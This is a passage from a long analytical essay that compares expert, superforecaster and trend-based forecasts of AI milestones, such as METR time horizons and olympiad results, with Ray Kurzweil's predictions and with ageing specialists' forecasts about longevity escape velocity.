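The two right-hand columns are harder to explain. The first shows when respondents expected unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second shows when they expected machines to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should logically be no later than the first, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Respondents received one of the two questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap.

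One likely reason is that, before answering the second question, respondents had to consider particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then name the occupation that machines would take over last. A surgeon's job brings to mind obstacles that the word "task" does not. Respondents also gave later dates when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year.

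In 2023, the researchers' date for AI being able to do all tasks was 2047, 18 years later than Kurzweil's 2029. Changing a few words in the question moves their answer by 69 years, so their surveys can't show that he is wrong by 18. The surveys do show that most researchers disagree with him and have no firm date of their own.

### An error in a well-known comparison

If experts know something useful about when AI will arrive, their dates should differ from other people's. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala tested this on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years away. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and that both looked like the predictions that had already failed.

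This result, which people still cite, rests on a mistake. In 2016 Grace noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each forecaster reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. Both agreed that this was an error. Their comparison is therefore not evidence that experts know as little as everyone else.

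The cluster of dates about twenty years ahead doesn't depend on that column. A forecast of twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience, but nobody will check it for a while. Kurzweil deserves some credit because his date has stayed at 2029 while the time remaining has shrunk from thirty years to three.

### Go

Go was the standard example of a game that machines couldn't play well, and several people predicted when a machine would beat the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016.

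| Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | judgement from outside the field | a hundred years, perhaps longer | about 80 years late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Blue, 2007 | expert judgement, relying on faster chips | by 2017 | 1 year late at most |
| Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, 2014 | expert judgement | perhaps ten years | 8 years late |
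| Nick Bostrom, philosopher, 2014 | trend in programs' ranks | about a decade | 8 years late |

Hsu got the date almost exactly right but the method wrong. He expected brute-force search like Deep Blue's to be enough, but AlphaGo relied on neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. We can't tell from one success whether a forecaster would be right again.

Bostrom and Coulom both underestimated how quickly Go programs would improve. The programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and Bostrom extended that rate. Neural networks then produced several years' worth of improvement in about two. Extrapolating from past performance can't predict a new method, and Coulom didn't foresee this one either, though he knew the existing methods better than almost anyone.

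### Olympiad gold

In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They forecast, among other things, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest maths contest for school pupils. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

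In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. This happened three years after the forecasts were made, five years earlier than the experts had predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had.

The institute later calculated how much probability each group had given to the progress that occurred on this and three other AI questions:

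| What happened by 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI progress, but the specialists gave the true outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other group did. The four results all depend on the same advances in language models, so they amount to little more than one test. Across all the tournament's questions that had come due by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected faster progress in some climate technologies than occurred, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

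Forecasters had also underestimated progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on the MATH benchmark for June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent, up from about 7, and the actual score was 50.3 percent.

Researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050. AI systems reached that level in 2025, about 25 years earlier than forecast.

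### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

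One early question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Institute offered a million dollars each. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI met the condition.

A forecast of 60 percent by 2040 isn't wrong because the event came early. But we can ask how likely it made an early date. If the chance is the same each year from late 2025 to the end of 2040, the chance of success within the first 1.2 of those 15.3 years is

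1 − 0.4^(1.2/15.3) ≈ 7 percent.

If the experts thought the chance would grow as AI improved, their figure for 2026 was even lower. One event with a 7 percent probability would not discredit their forecasts by itself, but the forecasts for the olympiad, the MATH problems and the Putnam competition also had large errors in the same direction. All of these errors concern mathematics, where a computer can generate a huge number of attempts and often check them.

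As TechTalks had suggested in 2022, mathematicians had no trend they could use to predict when this proof would come. A forecaster would have done better to follow AI's general progress in mathematics, which could be tracked through scores.

### A sceptic who keeps score

Experts have a different record on robots and cars. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. His predictions were much more sceptical than most at the time, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

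Brooks predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't serve fifty of America's hundred largest cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also predicted that electric cars wouldn't make up 30 percent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 percent. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks scored seven more predictions, some of them 18 months early because he thought the outcome was already certain. Only 19 of his predictions are still open.

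His scoring favours him in one respect. Most of his predictions give a "no earlier than" date, so they fail only if a product arrives before that date, and count as correct if it arrives decades later or never. He takes more risk with his "by" dates, and some have failed. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but neither company in the business was flying passengers that summer.

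Brooks also interprets his own words, as Kurzweil does. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers wherever they chose within part of a major city before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks replies that it doesn't deliver what companies promised in 2018, because staff can give the cars commands remotely and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. The difference is real, but a passenger would probably say that the car had no driver. However, Brooks relaxed his standard for driverless operation in his prediction about fifty cities, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

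Rodney Brooks is most surprised that he didn't foresee the exponential growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list of predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38 percent a year. He was vaguer about AI, predicting that a "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that its key paper already existed. Large language models fit both conditions, but he says he had no idea that they would be the next big thing and was lucky with the date.

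Brooks distinguishes the speed of research from the speed of large-scale deployment and of economy-wide change, and thinks people go wrong by assuming the three speeds are equal. His record supports this view, since he has been most reliable on machines that must work safely in streets and homes, where he has decades of feedback. The forecasters most surprised by AI were predicting test scores, which can rise as soon as a laboratory trains a better model.

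### The length of tasks

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a metric that could turn AI's abilities into a trend. Its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t = h the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50 percent time horizon. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and since 2019 the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

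A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks from this collection that take a person five hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or can replace a person for that long.

The doubling time has since become shorter, but how much shorter depends on the data. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced some tasks and added others, for a total of 228. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, these rates give very different dates:

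| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Tasks of one month (167 hours) | Tasks of one year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

All three rows extend the same metric, so the choice of starting year moves the last date by two and a half years. The choice of tasks matters too. With the old collection of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

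The curve is also hard to read because some of its early growth may have required little improvement in the AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

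### Forecasting the new trend

Forecasters who knew the trend still underestimated progress in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined METR soon afterwards, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, and gave a 20 percent chance to less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance to more than 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March her forecast already seemed much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

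Starting from 12 hours in early February, even the old doubling time of 196 days gives 38 hours by the end of December, almost the top of her range. But she warned that the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to show where the model began to fail.

LEAP's panellists did no better that spring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They forecast the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard. That length was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview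 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel also forecast when the figure would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from the Mythos result. If this stricter horizon grows as fast as the other one, it will reach eight hours in early 2027 at the slowest of METR's three rates. The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts on this question, whereas the experts were closer in the 2022 tournament.

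These errors favour trend extrapolation over expert judgement, at least for the metric itself. It is less clear what the metric means for real work. A rough research update listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written code changes that had passed a widely used benchmark's automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google. Naam also found that the gap had widened between June and October, which makes it harder to see the gap as only a delay, even though a factor of 33 amounts to less than two years of growth at a doubling time of 131 days.

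METR responded to such doubts in November with an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The trend in checkable tasks continued, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a good question is a large part of research, and developers find it hard to train models to do this because their choices can't be graded automatically.

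### Is progress itself speeding up?

If Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds for AI, AI should now be improving faster than before. METR staff tried to measure this directly by interviewing employees and studying internal data during eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

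The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

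Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of what METR saw.

A rival explanation does not involve AI speeding up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on a similar index also doubled, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. If Anthropic got the same benefit a year later, each company has had one speed-up, and there is no reason to expect another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities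 Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If a single change of method made the line steeper, it should stay straight at its new slope. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper, as in Kurzweil's equations. One year of data after the change can't distinguish the two explanations well, but a second doubling of the rate in 2027 would be hard to explain as a delayed effect of reasoning training.

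Experts on AI progress had again expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A second sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November OpenAI published this measure for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the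 second.

This change may also be partly a one-off. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If so, extending the new trend line would wrongly treat a one-time gain as a lasting rate of progress.

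Pretraining loss is a good metric in Kurzweil's sense, since it is precise and companies can measure it for every model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and has published his company's curve. But pretraining loss leaves out the later training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's loss also broke from its trend while two broader indexes of capability did not. METR suggests a possible explanation, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

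### Curves that promised too much

Trend-based forecasts of the milestone itself have often been too early. In 1977 Hans Moravec projected that hardware equal to a human brain would be available within ten years for the price of a medium-large computer. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, relying mainly on hardware progress, wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but he also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, which has not yet arrived.

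The most influential recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and far more capable than people in everything by about the end of that year. One of the models behind it extended METR's time horizons, but with a difference. In its faster version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, all the doublings together take

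d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = 10d.

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. Bess wrongly attributed this assumption of shrinking doubling times to Kurzweil. In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal attacked the assumption because it largely determines the answer before any data are used.

The assumption isn't absurd, however, because managing a two-year project takes few skills beyond those needed for a one-year project. An AI could therefore reach a point where a task's length stops being an obstacle, and its horizon would then rise steeply on any chart. Nobody knows where that point is, so the estimate of it relies on judgement.

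They have since revised their dates more than once. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and by November 2025 it was around 2030. The following month the group published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than the old one had. Early in 2026 they judged that the measurable quantities in the scenario had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In mid-2026, however, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. In November Mowshowitz thought that METR's findings at Anthropic put progress several months ahead of the original scenario.

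These forecasters publish their reasoning and admit when they change their minds, which few of the surveyed experts have had to do. But a model whose forecast moves by three years and then partly back within about a year is very sensitive to the latest measurements. A date taken from it should be given with a range of at least three years.

### What each date is for

The current forecasts look irreconcilable partly because they describe different achievements.

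| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI can do everything that any human being can do | 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, original scenario | AI programs better than the best human programmers | March 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's data, in Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research, then does nearly all of it | mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 |
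| Thomas Kwa's simple trend model, in METR's notes | AI does 99 percent of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if this century |
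| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. More than half the panellists must also agree that such a system exists, so they are partly forecasting their own opinion. This can cause confusion, and according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report on an earlier question of this kind.

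The median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives this century, and the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent. The conditional forecast reaches 75 percent by 2065, so the overall chance does not pass 50 percent until around 2057. These figures are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.

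Superforecasters have changed their minds the most. At the 2022 tournament, they gave about a 21 percent chance that Bostrom would declare by 2050 that general AI existed. Their median forecast is now three years earlier than the experts', although the questions differ.

Some of these dates are compatible because they rest on different definitions. AI could do nearly all AI research by 2032 but not outperform the best lawyers, accountants and managers until 2050, because mistakes in those jobs have serious consequences and good training data may be scarce. But an eighteen-year gap would be surprising if automated researchers made progress several times faster. Anyone who accepts both dates must believe that these jobs need something that faster AI research would produce only slowly.

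Kurzweil's date can't be reconciled with LEAP's in this way. His milestone includes everything in LEAP's plus physical skills, yet he expects it about two decades sooner. Brooks doesn't expect generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030. The Turing test, Kurzweil's looser version of the milestone, is much closer to what AI can already do. The experts put the chance of AI meeting LEAP's standard before 2039 at about 20 percent, so most of them would give Kurzweil's 2029 date a much lower chance.

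## The dispute over when ageing will be defeated

Some AI experts now give earlier dates than Kurzweil for advances in AI, but most specialists in ageing give dates decades later than his or no date. He expects longevity escape velocity by about 2032. His best-known opponent, the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago, thinks even a much smaller gain in life expectancy is implausible this century.

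Aubrey de Grey, a theorist of ageing, coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). At the time, several hopeful biologists mentioned in *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) thought medicine could lengthen human life by perhaps only 30 percent. De Grey now sees about an even chance of escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050, according to *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026).

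### How far Kurzweil's date has slipped

Around 2006, a 90-year-old man at a conference asked Kurzweil how much longer he would need to survive to live forever. Kurzweil said about ten years (Hiemstra, 2008, *Aging, Health and the Long Term*). He said fifteen years in *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009) and again in *Will Google's Ray Kurzweil live forever?* (2013). He later told Playboy "around 2029", according to Business Insider. An extract from his 2024 book says that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach this point by around 2030 (Kurzweil, 2024, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*). By March 2025 he was saying 2032.

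| When he said it | Expected date | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2006 | about 2016 | 10 | Hiemstra |
| July 2009 | 2024 | 15 | Spicer |
| April 2013 | 2028 | 15 | *Will Google’s Ray Kurzweil live forever?* |
| 2016 | about 2029 | 13 | Business Insider |
| June 2024 | about 2030 | 6 | Kurzweil |
| March 2025 | about 2032 | 7 | *Ray Kurzweil* |
| mid-2026 | 2032 | 6 | Hopewell |

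Kurzweil's predicted date slipped by eight years between 2009 and 2025, so he got only about half a year closer to it for each year that passed. At that pace he would reach it around 2039. But the date slipped unevenly, by four years between 2009 and 2013, only two in the next eleven years, and then two more in nine months. His date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029 throughout.

Kurzweil's related forecasts have also been too early. He told Hamilton (2005), in *Chasing Immortality*, that biotechnology would give people "mastery over our biology" by 2020. Coast to Coast AM's *Life Extension* (2005) reported his forecast that the human lifespan would reach about 120 by 2029. Life expectancy in the United States is about 79, so it would have to rise by about 41 years in the next three years.

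Kurzweil seldom attaches a probability to his forecast, but in an interview with Slate (2013), when he was 65, he gave himself an 80 percent chance of living until escape velocity. Since he might have died before it arrived, he must have been even more confident that it would come within a normal lifetime.

### From reading genes to simulating patients

Kurzweil's argument for an early date runs as follows:

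1. Biology has become an information technology, so its tools improve exponentially.
2. AI can search through and simulate far more candidate treatments than a laboratory can test.
3. Simulated trials will replace most of the slow trials in people.

Kurzweil expects the resulting drugs to keep many people alive until the 2030s, when robots the size of blood cells will repair what drugs can't. He thinks they will largely overcome ageing by the end of that decade.

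Doctors can already do some of the genetic reprogramming Kurzweil foresaw. In 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle-cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing drug that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. But each treatment targets a single known genetic fault, while Kurzweil himself says that at least a dozen processes contribute to ageing.

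The tools have also improved more slowly than he expected. In Techland's *An Interview With Ray Kurzweil* (2010), he said they were doubling in power every year and would be a thousand times more powerful in ten years. Sequencing a human genome cost about $30,000 that year and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of 60 in twelve years, whereas doubling every year would have cut it by a factor of about 4,000.

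Kurzweil's favourite evidence that AI can search biology is AlphaFold. He told Science Friday that it had worked out the shapes of 200 million proteins and got them "exactly correct". That overstates its accuracy, as AlphaFold's developers rated only about 35 percent of the predictions highly accurate and another 45 percent good enough for many uses. It still saved biologists an enormous amount of work.

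People have also taken drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, to act on it. The company had a candidate for further testing in about eighteen months. In a trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. However, only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

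Success rates are a better test than one drug. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and four colleagues counted the trials of molecules discovered with AI. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. With only ten results, the true Phase II rate could be from 12 to 74 percent.

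At the start of 2026, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed. AI has shortened the search for molecules and may have made them safer, but it hasn't measurably changed approval rates or the length of human trials.

### Why human trials are hard to replace

Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce in hours some of the main evidence on whether a drug is safe and works, which now takes years of trials. Simulation has already replaced some animal tests. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for the software that controls an artificial pancreas. But scientists know the equations for glucose and insulin much better than those for ageing, and the devices still had to go through trials in people.

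Kurzweil accepts that a simulation might make a dangerous drug appear safe. He answers that simulated trials can include far more patients than real ones, with many combinations of diseases. Adding patients reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help if the model of the body is wrong, because every simulated patient will share the mistake.

One of Kurzweil's own examples shows that a drug can act on its target as intended and still harm patients in ways its designers didn't expect. In 2005 he told Hamilton about a drug in its final trials that blocked an enzyme which destroys HDL, the "good" cholesterol. He called it very promising, though he said he wouldn't rely on any single drug. The drug was Pfizer's torcetrapib. In a trial with 15,000 people it raised HDL by 72 percent, but Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more people were dying on the drug than without it. The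 final count was 93 deaths with the drug and 59 without it.

The same approach has also worked, as with Repatha, the drug Kurzweil credits for his very low level of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. Repatha blocks the protein PCSK9, which became a target after geneticists found that people born with little of it have low cholesterol and less heart disease. The drug reached the market in 2015, twelve years after researchers first linked the PCSK9 gene to cholesterol.

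In his March 2025 talk, Kurzweil said "we found the COVID vaccine in two days". Moderna did design its vaccine in two days, drawing on years of research on related viruses, but testing and authorisation took another eleven months. Even that was unusually fast, partly because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. A trial of whether a treatment reduces deaths from ageing would take much longer, because ageing kills people much more slowly.

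Suppose a new drug normally takes four years to find and prepare, seven to test in people and one to get approved. If AI reduced the first four years to nothing, eight would remain, so a drug available in 2032 would have had to enter human trials in 2024. Kurzweil's date therefore depends on much shorter human trials or on drugs already well into testing.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has also followed an exponential trend, but a downward one. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about eightyfold. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

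Over part of the same period, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about 180,000, from about $95 million in 2001 to $500 in 2022. The number of new drugs the FDA approves each year roughly doubled, from the mid-twenties to around fifty, but drug companies' research spending also roughly doubled after inflation. Even a perfect forecast of sequencing prices would therefore have been almost no help in predicting how many new drugs a billion dollars of research would produce.

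Kurzweil himself inferred a milestone from a metric in a 2006 interview with Brown, *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality*. He pointed to the falling cost of sequencing and concluded that "in ten or fifteen years" the situation would be very different, with drugs designed to reprogram the body's chemistry precisely. Nothing in the interview shows how far the cost must fall before such drugs become possible.

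Scannell and his colleagues gave several reasons for the decline. A new drug has to improve on all the good ones already available, many of which are now cheap. Regulators become more cautious after each disaster. Companies tend to add staff and money without getting proportionally more drugs, and they overestimate the benefit of testing more molecules.

The last reason matters most for AI, because a company that speeds up its search with a misleading test will find bad drugs faster. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the search for drugs as a series of imperfect tests. They found that a small increase of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and a drug's effect in people could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

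Approvals per dollar stopped declining around 2010 and have recovered modestly since. Genetics probably helped, since a 2024 analysis found that drugs whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to market. This benefit of cheap sequencing is real but small compared with the 180,000-fold fall in price. Kurzweil could fairly reply that AI may help more than sequencing did, by predicting effects in people instead of just producing more data. If so, Phase II success rates should rise, because that is where most drugs turn out not to work.

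### The specialists' figures

Olshansky relies on life expectancy itself, a metric much closer to the milestone. Between 1840 and 2000, the highest national life expectancy for women rose by about three months a year, according to research described in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*. In 1990, while that trend was continuing, Olshansky predicted that average life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85.

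In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and three colleagues checked his 1990 forecast against death rates from 1990 to 2019. They studied Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries, including Japan, Switzerland and Spain. Gains in life expectancy had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expected only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. Life expectancy there is now about 85 for both sexes combined, so Olshansky's forecast has only just held up.

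"Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" defines radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year. Kurzweil's escape velocity requires a gain of at least one year per calendar year, which is more than three times as fast.

Gains in life expectancy slow because most people in rich countries already survive to old age. A baby saved from a fatal infection may gain 80 years, so saving one baby in 80 adds a year to the average. Preventing a fatal heart attack in an 85-year-old adds perhaps six years to that person's life, because another disease soon proves fatal. Olshansky compares this to Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer you play.

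He and his colleagues also calculated how far death rates would have to fall to raise life expectancy by one year. For men, going from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5 percent fall. For women, going from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3 percent fall, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*. To reach 110, medicine would have to cure or eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

A simple rule gives the requirement for escape velocity. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age. For someone to become a year older without losing any remaining life expectancy, death rates at every later age must fall by

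1 − 2^(−1/8) ≈ 8.3 percent

in that year, and by the same percentage every year after that. After ten years they would be 58 percent lower. The American death rate, adjusted for age, fell by about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. By the same rule, that gave people back about six weeks per year.

Kurzweil says that diligent people already get back up to four months of life expectancy for each year that passes. Even if he is right, that gain must triple between 2025 and 2032 to reach twelve months, which means growing by 17 percent a year. He has published no series of measurements showing such growth, and for whole populations the gain has been shrinking. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found that improvement slowed after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* projects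 that people born between 1939 and 2000 will gain life expectancy 37 to 52 percent more slowly than earlier generations did. The slowdown remains even if death rates improve twice as much as expected.

The usual roles are therefore reversed in this dispute, with the specialists extending a measured trend and Kurzweil predicting that new technology will break it. He can't accuse them of assuming that today's pace will continue, because their forecasts already allow for changes in it.

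### How long would a trial take?

To prove that a treatment slows ageing, researchers would have to show that people who take it fall ill or die later than those who don't. The best-known proposed trial, of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. Its organisers first discussed it with the FDA in 2015, and at the start of 2026 they still hadn't raised the money to begin.

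The length of a trial depends on the size of the effect. If half the participants get the treatment, the number of deaths needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it is roughly

31/(ln r)²,

where r is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other. A drug that makes people one year younger in terms of their risk of dying has an r of about 0.917, so researchers would need about 4,200 deaths. They could get these by following 40,000 seventy-year-olds for five years. If the drug took ten years off, r would be 0.42, and 42 deaths would be enough. A thousand people would supply them in about three years.

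This calculation supports Kurzweil's view in one respect, because a treatment as powerful as he imagines wouldn't need a very long trial. But escape velocity could also come from many small improvements, each adding a few months of life, and proving those one by one would be very slow.

### Austad's bet with Olshansky

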